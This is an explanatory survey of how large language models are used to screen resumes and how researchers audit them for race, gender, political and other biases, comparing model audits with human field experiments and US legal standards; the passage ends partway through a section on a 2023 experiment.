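# Bias in resume screening by large language models: race, gender, politics and attributes the model is not given

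## How a language model screens resumes and how bias is measured

Resume screening is the stage of hiring at which an employer narrows a pool of applicants to the few worth interviewing. For a long time people did this by reading resumes, and later they used software that searched for keywords or ranked applicants. Employers can now also use a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. The employer writes an instruction in ordinary English, adds the resume and gets an answer. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, a survey of the field by Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025), reports that the average job posting draws more than 100 candidates, which explains the method's appeal.

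A language model's answer may depend on something that should not count. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, sex, color, religion or national origin. Lawyers call these protected attributes. The law protects political views only in some places. Researchers have tested whether these attributes change a language model's decisions, and their findings vary with the model, the year and the test. Some of that variation comes from differences in what the model received and how the researchers counted the results.

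### From resume to decision

Suppose an employer needs an accounts payable clerk, and this invented resume arrives:

> Emily Walsh. Bookkeeper, Hillside Dental, 2019–2024. Reconciled accounts monthly and ran payroll for 14 staff. Associate degree in accounting. Languages: English, Spanish. Interests: women's volleyball.

The employer's software gives the model an instruction, such as "Is this applicant suitable for the post of accounts payable clerk? Answer yes or no," followed by the resume. The model has received no training for this specific task and no examples of good and bad clerks, so its answer depends on the instruction, the resume and what it learned beforehand. Researchers call this zero-shot screening, where a "shot" is a worked example.

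Software first splits the resume into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and passes these lists through a series of layers. Each layer adjusts every token's list based on the tokens before it, so by the last layer the list for "payroll" can include information about who ran the payroll and where. The model processes the applicant's name the same way as the work history, and because the name is at the top of the resume, it can affect the lists for every later line.

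At the end of the prompt the model computes a score, z, for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. For the token "yes" the formula is

p(yes) = exp(z_yes / T) / Σ exp(z_i / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice. As T approaches zero, the most probable token takes all the probability. Say that at the ordinary setting, T = 1, "yes" has a probability of 0.62 and "no" 0.35, with the remainder spread over other words. At temperature zero the model outputs "yes", and the software moves Walsh to the list for a phone interview.

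A different name at the top of the resume might lower Walsh's 0.62 to 0.55. She would still get her interview, and someone who looked only at decisions would see no effect. The same drop could mean rejection for an applicant who started at 0.50. Yes/no decisions therefore reveal a name's influence only for applicants near the cutoff, which is one reason audits need so many resumes.

Published audits use much the same procedure. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) told each of 14 models to act as a human resources manager and decide whether to advance a candidate to a phone screen. The prompt gave the firm, job title, location and date of a real posting, followed by an invented candidate's profile in labeled JSON fields. They set the temperature to zero, required a one-word answer, and used a program to find the first "yes" or "no" in the reply. They counted replies with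 neither word as failures and excluded them.

In *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models could tell if a resume was appropriate for a job category. They took 334 anonymized resumes in information technology, teaching and construction from a public collection and added names, pronouns and email addresses. Without training for the task, Google's Bard sorted 94.4% of resumes correctly, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 93.6%, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude 68.2%. The models only had to recognize, for example, that a resume was a teacher's, which is much easier than choosing the better of two teachers.

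### Yes or no, a score, or a ranking

Yes/no classification is the simplest form of screening and the easiest to audit, because each applicant either advances or does not. The number of places is not fixed, so a lenient model can accept nearly everyone. Acceptance rates then differ little between groups, even if the model prefers one of them.

In numerical scoring, the employer instead asks the model for a score, say from 0 to 100, and interviews everyone who reaches a cutoff or those with the highest scores. An auditor can compare average scores between groups and so detect differences too small to change a yes/no answer. A small difference has little effect on who gets interviewed unless many applicants score near the cutoff. For example, if two groups differ by one point on average and many applicants score 79 or 80, a cutoff of 80 can produce a large difference in interview rates.

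Ranking puts applicants in order. One method is direct comparison, in which the prompt contains two or more resumes and the model picks the strongest or sorts them all. Because the applicants compete with each other, a slight preference between two who are nearly equal can decide who gets the place, even when the model would have accepted both if it had assessed them separately.

The other way uses embeddings and needs no written answer. A model converts the job description into one list of numbers and each resume into another, and the software ranks resumes by how closely the lists point in the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

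similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the job's embedding is (0.8, 0.6), the first resume's is (0.6, 0.8) and the second's is (1, 0). Each vector has length 1, so the first resume's similarity to the job is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 and the second's is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.80. The first resume therefore ranks higher. If the resume text includes the applicant's name, the name affects the embedding, and the employer has no prompt in which to tell the model to ignore it.

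Real systems combine these forms. Fabris and colleagues note that software that extracts information from resumes and scores it against job descriptions can be used either to find candidates or to screen them. Veldanda and colleagues also tried a two-step process in which the model summarizes the resume and then classifies the summary. An employer might prefer this because a short summary is quick to check against many jobs. Summarizing also adds a step at which the model may drop or keep details unrelated to the work.

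### When the model does not have the attribute

People call a screening system "blind" to race or politics in very different situations. Emily Walsh's resume can illustrate each one.

Even if a resume has no field for race or sex, the applicant's name signals both. In a paired-resume test, an auditor replaces a name such as "Emily Walsh" with "Lakisha Washington", leaves every other word unchanged and submits the resume again. If the model always gives the same answer to the same input, any difference between the two decisions is caused by the name. An auditor can also add or delete a line that states an attribute outright, such as one about volunteering for a political party.

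With the name deleted, the resume still lists Spanish and mentions women's volleyball, from which a reader would guess the applicant's sex. Such details are proxies, information from which someone can infer a protected attribute. Fabris and colleagues give names and spoken languages as examples that may correlate heavily with certain migration backgrounds. Removing every proxy is much harder than removing the name, partly because some proxies, such as a language, may also be qualifications for the job.

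Finally, suppose Walsh is a registered Republican, but nothing in her resume mentions it. After the model has made its decisions, an auditor looks up the applicants' parties in the voter roll and compares the acceptance rates of Republicans and Democrats. Party is then a non-input attribute, because the auditor knows it but nobody gave it to the model as a field or a statement. A difference between the two rates would be real, but it would not show that the model had responded to party. The groups might also differ in experience, occupation or where they live, and the resume might reveal any of these. The auditor cannot switch the party label and run the test again, because the input contains no such label.

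Attaching attributes after the decision is ordinary practice in employment law. US federal guidelines on selection procedures direct employers to keep records that show the effect of their procedures by race, sex and ethnic group, and to adopt safeguards against improper use of those records (US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). An employer can therefore keep an applicant's race on file for auditing and withhold it from the person or system that makes the decision.

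### Measuring a gap

In a hypothetical pool of 40 applicants, half are from group A and half are from group B. We assume for now that someone knows which of them could do the job.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 20 | 20 |
| Suitable applicants | 10 | 10 |
| Suitable applicants advanced | 8 | 6 |
| Unsuitable applicants advanced | 2 | 1 |
| All applicants advanced | 10 | 7 |

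The callback gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the rates at which two groups are advanced. If group A's rate is 10/20, or 50%, and group B's is 7/20, or 35%, the gap is 15 points. The sign depends on the order of subtraction. Gao and colleagues subtract the rate for Black-coded names from the rate for White-coded names, so a positive gap means that resumes with White-coded names advanced at a higher rate, and a negative gap means that those with Black-coded names did.

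The true-positive-rate gap compares the groups using only suitable applicants. The screener advanced 8 of the 10 suitable people in group A and 6 of the 10 in group B, or 80% against 60%, so the gap is 20 percentage points. Veldanda and colleagues used this measure, which computer scientists also call the equal opportunity gap.

The impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. For group B it is 35/50, or 0.70.

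These measures can give different results. For example, if 12 people in group A and 8 in group B are suitable, and the screener advances 9 and 6 of them plus one unsuitable person from each group, the totals advanced are still 10 and 7. The callback gap is still 15 points and the impact ratio still 0.70, but the true-positive rates are both 75% (9/12 and 6/8), so there is no gap between them. Whether the screener is fair then depends on whether the label "suitable" can be trusted. If the label came from past managers' ratings, it may reflect their prejudices, a kind of error that Fabris and colleagues warn about in hiring data. Veldanda and colleagues took their labels from the job category of each resume, which avoids relying on managers' ratings but is weak evidence of who would do the job well.

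A paired-resume test measures the callback gap without requiring anyone to label which candidates are suitable. Both versions of each resume have the same qualifications, so the two groups are equally suitable by construction. Pairs in which both versions get the same answer cancel out, so the gap equals (b − c) / n, where b is the number of pairs in which only the White-coded name advances, c is the number in which only the Black-coded name advances, and n is the total number of pairs.

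To judge whether chance alone could produce the difference, Gao and colleagues use McNemar's test:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

A χ² above about 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. With 1,000 pairs, 60 favoring White-coded names and 40 favoring Black-coded names, the callback gap is 2 points and χ² is 19²/100 = 3.61, just below the threshold. With 10,000 pairs in the same proportions, the gap is still 2 points but χ² is about 39.6. Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 pairs on each model, four for every job posting. Because pairs from the same posting are not independent, they also checked their results with methods that treat each posting as a unit.

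A study that uses few resumes or sets a high threshold for bias can miss a small preference. Veldanda and colleagues flagged gaps in true-positive rate above 15% and tested separately for statistical significance. A preference of 2 or 3 percentage points would fall far below that threshold, and with a few hundred resumes it would seldom be statistically significant. A study of that size that reports "no detectable bias" therefore can't rule out a gap as large as those economists have measured among human employers.

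### The legal yardsticks

Disparate treatment, one of two kinds of discrimination under US law, means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. Kline, Rose and Walters explain in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022) that an employer engages in it if the decision to contact an applicant depends on perceived race or sex, whatever the motive. A paired-resume test is a direct check for disparate treatment.

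Disparate impact arises when a practice disadvantages one group more than others without mentioning the attribute that defines the group. Kline and colleagues cite a lawsuit in which the EEOC alleged that a trucking company's physical abilities test had this effect on women. Under the EEOC guidelines, a procedure with adverse impact generally counts as discrimination unless the employer has validated it by producing evidence that it measures something important to the job.

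The four-fifths rule is a rough test for adverse impact. Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Group B's ratio of 0.70 is below that threshold, but the guidelines make allowance for small numbers, and the difference between 7 and 10 selections out of 20 could easily be due to chance. A ratio above 0.80 can still count as adverse impact under the guidelines if the difference is both statistically and practically significant.

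The rule's future is in doubt because the EEOC plans to rescind its interpretive rules in these guidelines, which date from 1978. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, and the agency did not expect the change to affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review. Auditors can compute the impact ratio whether or not the rules are rescinded.

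### How human employers compare

A 2-point gap in a model's decisions is hard to judge without knowing how people decide on the same resumes. Two field experiments provide most of the human data for this comparison, and audits of language models have borrowed their methods and often their lists of names.

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 fictitious resumes in 2001 and 2002 in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for jobs in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. They chose names by comparing the birth certificates of Black and White babies in Massachusetts, then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested and dropped names that people didn't link to the expected race. They assigned the remaining names to resumes at random.

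Resumes with White-sounding names drew a callback 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for resumes with Black-sounding names, a difference of about 50%. The economists estimated that a White-sounding name brought as many extra callbacks as eight more years of experience. A stronger resume raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% under a White-sounding name but only from 6.19% to 6.70% under a Black-sounding one, so better credentials did not close the gap.

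Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge that a callback is not a job offer. Some employers may also not have noticed the name or its racial association. A name can also suggest social class, but Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relation between callbacks and the typical education of mothers who chose each name, which is evidence against class as the explanation.

Kline and colleagues ran a far larger version between 2019 and 2021. They sent about 83,600 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US employers, through the companies' own hiring websites. Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively White names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black ones. The raw gap rounds to 2.0 points. After adjustment for other features of the applications it is 2.1, which is the original article's headline estimate. Gao and colleagues cite a lower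 figure from this experiment, 1.6 points, which they describe as the gap after adjusting for employer and occupation.

The gaps in the two experiments are more alike in percentage points than as ratios. The lower contact rate divided by the higher is 0.67 in Bertrand and Mullainathan, below the four-fifths threshold, and 0.92 in Kline and colleagues, above it. Yet chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap in Kline and colleagues (p < 10⁻³²). When employers contact a quarter of all applicants, a 2-point gap is small relative to the contact rate, so the four-fifths rule alone would not flag it. The rule would also miss a 2-point gap from a language model that accepts most of the resumes it receives.

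Kline and colleagues also varied signals of political leaning, and J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States*, a summary of the experiment, reports no significant discrimination based on them. The racial gap differed widely between companies, and the fifth of firms with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gap between men and women was close to zero, but some companies favored men and others favored women, with a standard deviation across companies of 2.7 points. An average near zero across many employers, or across many job postings screened by one model, can therefore hide sizable preferences in both directions.

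## Experiments that change only the applicant's name

Economists who tested human employers had to send out resumes and wait for calls. A language model responds in seconds, so researchers can repeat the experiment on many models with far more resumes. A June 2026 audit by Gao and colleagues makes it easy to compare models because it tested all 14 on the same invented applicants for the same jobs.

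### Fourteen models, one set of applicants

Gao and colleagues sampled real entry-level job postings from a commercial database, matching the mix of large firms in Kline and colleagues' field experiment, and kept 6,006 after exclusions. The two profiles in each pair differ only in the name, and the distinctively White and Black names come from the economists' lists. The model is given one profile at a time and is not told about the other one in the pair.

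OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, advanced White-coded names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black-coded ones. None of the 13 later models significantly favored White-coded names, and several favored Black-coded ones. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the largest gap in that direction, at 3.01 points.

In the table, a positive gap favors White-coded names or men, and a negative gap favors Black-coded names or women. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals. "Advanced" is the share of profiles in the race test that got a yes.

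| Model | Developer | Released | Advanced | Race gap, points | Gender gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | OpenAI | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12 [+1.82, +2.43] | +1.92 [+1.71, +2.13] |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Anthropic | Mar 2024 | 25% | −0.35 [−0.73, +0.02] | −5.80 [−6.12, −5.48] |
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | Jul 2024 | 48% | −0.61 [−0.87, −0.35] | −1.85 [−2.04, −1.65] |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Meta | Jul 2024 | 42% | −3.01 [−3.50, −2.51] | −0.84 [−1.18, −0.52] |
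| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Meta | Nov 2024 | 52% | −0.16 [−0.40, +0.07] | −0.53 [−0.72, −0.34] |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Google | Jun 2025 | 40% | −0.37 [−0.73, −0.01] | −0.03 [−0.29, +0.22] |
| GPT-oss-120b | OpenAI | Aug 2025 | 13% | −0.16 [−0.61, +0.27] | −0.68 [−0.93, −0.43] |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | Aug 2025 | 44% | −1.04 [−1.42, −0.66] | −2.12 [−2.41, −1.82] |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | Oct 2025 | 46% | −0.70 [−0.94, −0.44] | −0.41 [−0.59, −0.23] |
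| Grok-4.1-fast | xAI | Nov 2025 | 58% | −0.40 [−0.75, −0.07] | not reported |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Alibaba | Feb 2026 | 49% | −1.04 [−1.32, −0.73] | −0.63 [−0.85, −0.42] |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenAI | Mar 2026 | 78% | −0.14 [−0.48, +0.21] | +0.11 [−0.14, +0.35] |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Google | Mar 2026 | 53% | −0.67 [−0.87, −0.47] | −0.18 [−0.34, −0.03] |
| GLM-5.1 | Zhipu | Apr 2026 | 65% | −1.60 [−1.91, −1.29] | −0.67 [−0.91, −0.43] |

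The audit lists Claude Haiku 4.5 as an October 2024 release, which appears to be a slip for October 2025.

Testing 14 models raises the odds that at least one gap will look significant by chance. Gao and colleagues therefore also applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. After this correction, the race gaps of Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast are no longer significant, but seven models still significantly favor Black-coded names.

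GPT-3.5's race gap is almost the same size as the 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues measured among human employers. But because GPT-3.5 advanced 91% of applicants, its impact ratio is about 0.98, which passes the four-fifths rule. The relative gap is larger for rejections. GPT-3.5 rejected roughly 10% of applicants with Black-coded names and 8% of those with White-coded names, so a Black-coded name raised the risk of rejection by about a quarter.

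### Why only the split pairs count

GPT-3.5 advanced both applicants in roughly 21,000 pairs of profiles and rejected both in roughly 1,500. It advanced only the applicant with the White-coded name in 953 pairs, and only the applicant with the Black-coded name in 443. Statisticians call the 1,396 pairs in which only one applicant advanced discordant.

The pairs with matching answers cancel out, so the callback gap is:

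(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 = 2.12%

McNemar's test also uses only the discordant pairs. If race had no effect, each of them would be equally likely to favor either name, like a coin toss. In 1,396 tosses the expected count is 698 heads, with a standard deviation of √1,396 / 2, or about 18.7. The observed 953 is 255 above the expected count, which is more than 13 standard deviations. McNemar's statistic is the square of that distance, with a small correction for counting in whole numbers:

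χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

That is so far above the 3.84 threshold that chance is not a plausible explanation.

Pairs in which both applicants got the same answer still affect the size of the gap because they count in the denominator. If Gao and colleagues had added 20,000 pairs of applicants so strong that GPT-3.5 advanced them all, the statistic would still be 186, but the gap would fall to 510/44,024, or 1.16 points. A callback gap therefore depends partly on how many borderline applicants the auditor includes, so the same model could show a larger or smaller gap in another employer's pool.

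Two models can have similar race gaps even if one gives split answers far more often. Google's Gemma-4-31B-it gave split answers in only 547 pairs, the fewest of any model, and 65% of those favored the Black-coded name. OpenAI's GPT-oss-120b gave split answers in 2,803 pairs, of which 1,421 favored the Black-coded name and 1,382 favored the White-coded name. Its race gap is too small to distinguish from zero, but its decisions were unstable. The model advanced only about 13% of applicants, including roughly 3,100 with White-coded names. In 1,382 of those cases, more than 40%, it rejected the identical applicant with the Black-coded name.

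Some of these reversals may come from individual names and some from random variation, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. The audit can't separate the two because it didn't submit identical profiles more than once. Either could lead the model to reject an individual applicant even when the group average is near zero.

### Gaps between men and women

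For the gender test, Gao and colleagues paired men's and women's names within each race, which gave 48,048 pairs per model. GPT-3.5 favored men by 1.92 points. Ten of the other 12 models significantly favored women, although Gemma's gap of 0.18 points was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku had by far the largest gap, at 5.80 points. It advanced only the woman in 3,926 pairs and only the man in 1,137.

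Gao and colleagues find that the race and gender gaps are positively correlated across models and suggest that the two have a common cause. In their published figures, the correlation is about 0.31 across the 13 models with both results, but it falls to about −0.07 without GPT-3.5, so it depends entirely on that one model. Among the later models, a strong preference on one attribute does little to help an employer predict the other. Claude 3 Haiku strongly favored women but had no significant race gap, while Llama-3.1-8B had the largest preference for Black-coded names and a gender gap of less than a point.

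The race gaps also average over men and women. If a model favored Black women over White women and White men over Black men, the two effects could cancel. An earlier experiment found that pattern.

### Earlier audits of GPT-3.5 and its contemporaries

An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5 to score about 361,000 invented resumes for 20 entry-level jobs on a scale from 0 to 100. They drew each applicant's experience, education and skills at random from real-world distributions and then assigned a name at random, rather than comparing pairs of resumes that differed only in the name. With that many resumes, the racial and gender groups have nearly equal qualifications on average, so a difference in their average scores measures the effect of the name.

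Relative to comparable White men, White women scored 0.223 points higher, Black women 0.379 points higher and Black men 0.303 points lower. A Black-coded name therefore lowered men's scores by 0.303 points and raised women's by 0.156. These effects average −0.074, which matches the study's overall race effect and was not significant at the 5% level. An auditor who compared Black and White applicants without separating men and women would probably have missed the penalty for Black men.

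An average loss of 0.3 points on a 100-point scale can affect who gets hired. GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so this average could mean that six Black men in every hundred lost five points and the others lost nothing. Those who dropped from 80 to 75 would fail a cutoff of 80. An and colleagues estimated that with this cutoff, which about 35% of applicants met, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to be hired than comparable White men. Black women were 1.7 points more likely to be hired, and White women were 1.4 points more likely.

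The preference for women appeared in both female-dominated and male-dominated jobs. It was larger for applicants from California and New York than for those from Florida, Georgia and Texas, where the penalty for Black men seemed larger. An and colleagues treat the geographic difference as suggestive because it involves only five states.

The researchers later added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. Their summary in VoxDev, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five models scored women higher and most scored Black men lower than White men.

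*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) used real applications, which are less tidy than invented resumes. They came from 801 people who had applied for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. The researchers made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders. To keep the application consistent, they changed titles and pronouns along with the name, and they replaced the applicant's college with one of three large Texas universities chosen without regard to race or gender. The models read the resume and a transcript of the applicant's recorded interview answers, wrote a summary and gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

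The eight models in this working paper rated women moderately higher than men. They generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates higher than White ones too, although the differences were smaller in models from the French company Mistral. One possible explanation was that the models favored candidates who reflected the school district's diversity. Gaebler and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 by replacing the district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, and the pattern remained.

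Gaebler and colleagues expanded the test to 11 models for the published article. In the supplemental material, they convert the rating differences into hiring rates and find gaps of a few percentage points, largest at the strictest cutoffs. By comparison, a model's ratings of the same applicant varied by around half a point on the five-point scale in preliminary runs.

Other audits from this period had mixed results. *The Silicon Ceiling* (Armstrong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reported racial and gender disparities in GPT-3.5. *JobFair* (2024), which compared male, female and neutral versions of each resume, found that seven of ten models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry.

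Most of these experiments include GPT-3.5, but their results for it conflict. The model favored men and White-coded names in Gao and colleagues' audit. It favored women and penalized Black men in An and colleagues' experiment. It rated both women and minority applicants higher in Gaebler and colleagues' tests. Veldanda and colleagues detected no race or gender bias in it.

The studies may disagree partly because they used different versions of GPT-3.5, several of which OpenAI released under nearly the same name. Gaebler and colleagues used one from January 2024, whereas Gao and colleagues date theirs to May 2023. Versions can't be the whole explanation, because *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two resume-screening studies of the same dated version, one of which found extensive race and gender bias and the other none. The experiments also used different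 jobs, resumes and forms of answer. GPT-3.5's preference for White men is therefore specific to a particular test, and an employer who used the model for another task could have seen the opposite.

### Embedding models and the 85% figure

The most widely reported result comes from models that rank resumes without generating text. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models (e5-mistral-7b-instruct, GritLM-7B and SFR-Embedding-Mistral) on 554 real resumes and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. They put a first name and the surname Williams at the top of each resume. About equal numbers of Black and White Americans have that surname, so only the first name signaled race. For each job description, they selected the 10% of resumes with the highest cosine similarity to it and tested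 whether each group made up an equal share of the selections.

Three models and nine occupations gave 27 tests. White-associated names had a significant advantage in 23 of them (85.1%). Men's names had an advantage in 51.9% and women's names in 11.1%, with no significant difference in the rest.

HR Dive, a trade publication, reported that the tools "favored White-associated names 85% of the time". The figure is a percentage of statistical tests, though readers could easily take it to mean applicants or decisions. A test can be significant even when the groups differ only slightly. In the schoolteacher category, 20 resumes with 80 names each make 1,600 documents, of which 160 are selected for each of the 52 job descriptions, for a total of 8,320 selections. If one test covers all those selections, a split of 4,251 to 4,069, or 51.1% for White-associated names, is enough for significance at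 the 5% level.

The choice of names also determined which race came out ahead. In the main experiment, Wilson and Caliskan used White names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large collection of text, to reflect the relative size of the two populations. When they substituted White names that were about as common as the Black ones, Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The models may have responded to how common a name was. That would still harm many Black applicants, because distinctively Black names are less common, but it would make the main experiment weaker evidence that the models responded to race.

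Name familiarity can't explain every difference in the study. It could explain why White men had the advantage over Black men in all 27 tests, since the White men's names were more common. But the Black women's names were about as common as the Black men's, and Black women still did better than Black men in 66.7% of tests and worse in only 14.8%. An and colleagues found a similar penalty for Black men in scores from GPT-3.5, a different kind of model.

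### Favored for the job and offered less money

A model's preference in one decision may not carry over to another. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) asked models whether they would hire an applicant, how qualified the applicant was and what salary they would offer. The paper appeared in April 2026 but is based on a 2024 master's thesis, and it covers models from around the time of the thesis, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0, Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 2. They used 120 resumes from 24 fields. In one experiment they added common men's or women's names, and in another they used gender-neutral names followed by pronouns.

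Across all the models, women were 14.46% more likely to be hired than otherwise identical men. This is a ratio of two rates, so the gap in percentage points would be smaller. The difference varied widely between models. With the basic prompt and gendered names, it was significant in only two of six, GPT-3.5 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

Most of the models nevertheless offered women less pay than men, the exceptions being GPT-4 and Gemini. The widest gap was in consulting, where Mistral's model offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. Across all industries, the gap was less than 3 cents. The researchers asked each question separately, so a model could not have offset a better chance of being hired with lower pay.

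Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues found a similar salary gap in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (November 2026), again mostly with older models. They asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 resumes, each in male and female versions for six racial or ethnic groups. Each model answered once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior human resources expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions got a higher average estimate, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

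Those versions differed in more than the name. The male resumes also contained words such as "decisive", and the female ones contained words such as "empathetic". Keita and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on 300 resumes, changing only the name, honorific and pronouns. The male details raised the estimate in three of four models in the recruiter role but only one of four in the expert role.

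One of the models, GPT-4o-mini, estimated $899 more on average for the male version, including the effect of the wording. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the same model favored women by 1.85 points when choosing applicants for a phone screen. An employer that used it for both tasks could advance more women and then offer them less money than men.

### Tests of newer models

The models in most of these experiments are now old. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer ones in September 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. They put 40 names on each of 12 invented job applications, and did the same for loans and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons by race and gender was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

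On the yes/no hiring question, callback rates for Black-coded and White-coded names differed by 0.2 percentage points, or about one of the 600 decisions the five models together made for each racial group. On a five-point rating scale, Black-coded names scored 0.047 points higher, in the same direction as most of Gao and colleagues' results, but the difference was not statistically significant after the correction.

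Twelve applications is a small sample. If most were clear acceptances or clear rejections, a preference would seldom have changed the model's yes/no answers. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that the small number of profiles limits how far their results generalize.

Qwen3.5-397B is in both audits, and its results can be reconciled. Gao and colleagues found that it favored Black-coded names by 1.04 points. In Vohra and Ravikiran's newer audit, it made only 120 yes/no hiring decisions per racial group, so a gap of that size would amount to about one decision. Their yes/no test is precise enough to rule out an average gap of more than about half a point across the five models on those 12 applications. But a 1-point gap in Qwen3.5-397B alone would move that average by only about 0.2 points, and they give results for individual models only for ratings and rankings.

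*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, November 2026) similarly found little or no bias in the four models it tested, using 210 resumes for 14 kinds of job. The study varied names associated with race and ethnicity, and Indian surnames associated with particular castes. The caste test matters because most audits use American names and racial categories, while employers outside the United States may use the same models.

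### Did post-training reverse the gap?

Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal between GPT-3.5 and later models came from post-training. After a language model learns to predict text, its developer trains it further on example answers and ratings of its output, partly to discourage prejudiced responses. In their account, GPT-3.5 reproduced a preference for White applicants from its training text, later post-training pushed models past neutrality, and improved methods have since brought some of them back toward it. OpenAI's models fit this account, with race gaps of +2.12 points in 2023, −0.61 in 2024 and −0.14 in 2026.

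In the published version of *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler and colleagues propose a similar cause for their own results. They hypothesize that post-training meant to correct bias produced the slight preference for women and non-White candidates. The hypothesis also fits Gao and colleagues' results, in which all 13 later models, from eight developers, have race gaps below zero, though some are too small to be significant. GPT-3.5 judged the same names and had a gap above zero, which is evidence against the possibility that a peculiarity of the name lists pushed all the later models in one direction.

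None of these studies tested the cause, however, and some of the evidence fits poorly. GPT-3.5 is the only 2023 model in the audit, so its result may reflect that particular model rather than its generation. Gaebler and colleagues found the preference for women in Claude 2 and Mistral 7B, which are also from 2023. The newest models have not all returned to neutrality either. GLM-5.1, the most recent in Gao and colleagues' audit, has the second-largest gap in favor of Black-coded names. Meta's two models came out four months apart and differ by almost 3 points, which may have more to do with their size than their date.

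A direct test would compare the same model before and after post-training. Meta has released both versions of Llama-3.1-8B, so an auditor could run the 24,024 pairs through each. The earlier version is poor at following instructions and might not answer yes or no, but the auditor could compare the probabilities it assigns to the two words. If the preference for Black-coded names appeared only in the later version, post-training would be the likely cause, at least for that model.

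## Experiments that state politics, pregnancy, parental leave or disability

Researchers testing for bias over politics, pregnancy, parental leave or disability have to state these attributes in the resume, because a name can't signal them the way it can signal race and gender. Veldanda and colleagues did this in 2023 for the first three, and their experiment is still the main evidence on them. Developers have long since replaced the models it tested, so its results don't describe current models.

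### Three sentences added to 334 resumes

The full collection held 2,484 resumes in 24 job categories. Limits on how many requests they could send to the models led Veldanda and colleagues to concentrate on three categories with very different shares of women. In the matching US occupations, women were 4.2% of workers in construction, 26.7% in computing and 73.3% in education. They gave each of the 334 resumes four names, one for each combination of race (Black or White) and gender, which made 1,336 versions. They then added one of these statements:

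- **Parental leave.** The applicant had spent the past two years on maternity or paternity leave with two young children.
- **Pregnancy.** Women's resumes ended with "Please note that I am currently pregnant".
- **Politics.** The applicant was "proud to actively support" the Democratic or the Republican Party through volunteer work.

Few applicants would mention a pregnancy or their political affiliation on a resume. Veldanda and colleagues call their experiments with these attributes stress tests, and point out that hiring software could find the same facts elsewhere, such as on social media, and add them to the prompt. US law forbids employers to discriminate on the basis of pregnancy.

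The researchers asked the model "Is this resume appropriate for the … job category?", told it to answer only yes or no, and set the temperature to zero. They asked about each category using resumes from all three, so the right answer was no for about two-thirds of the resumes.

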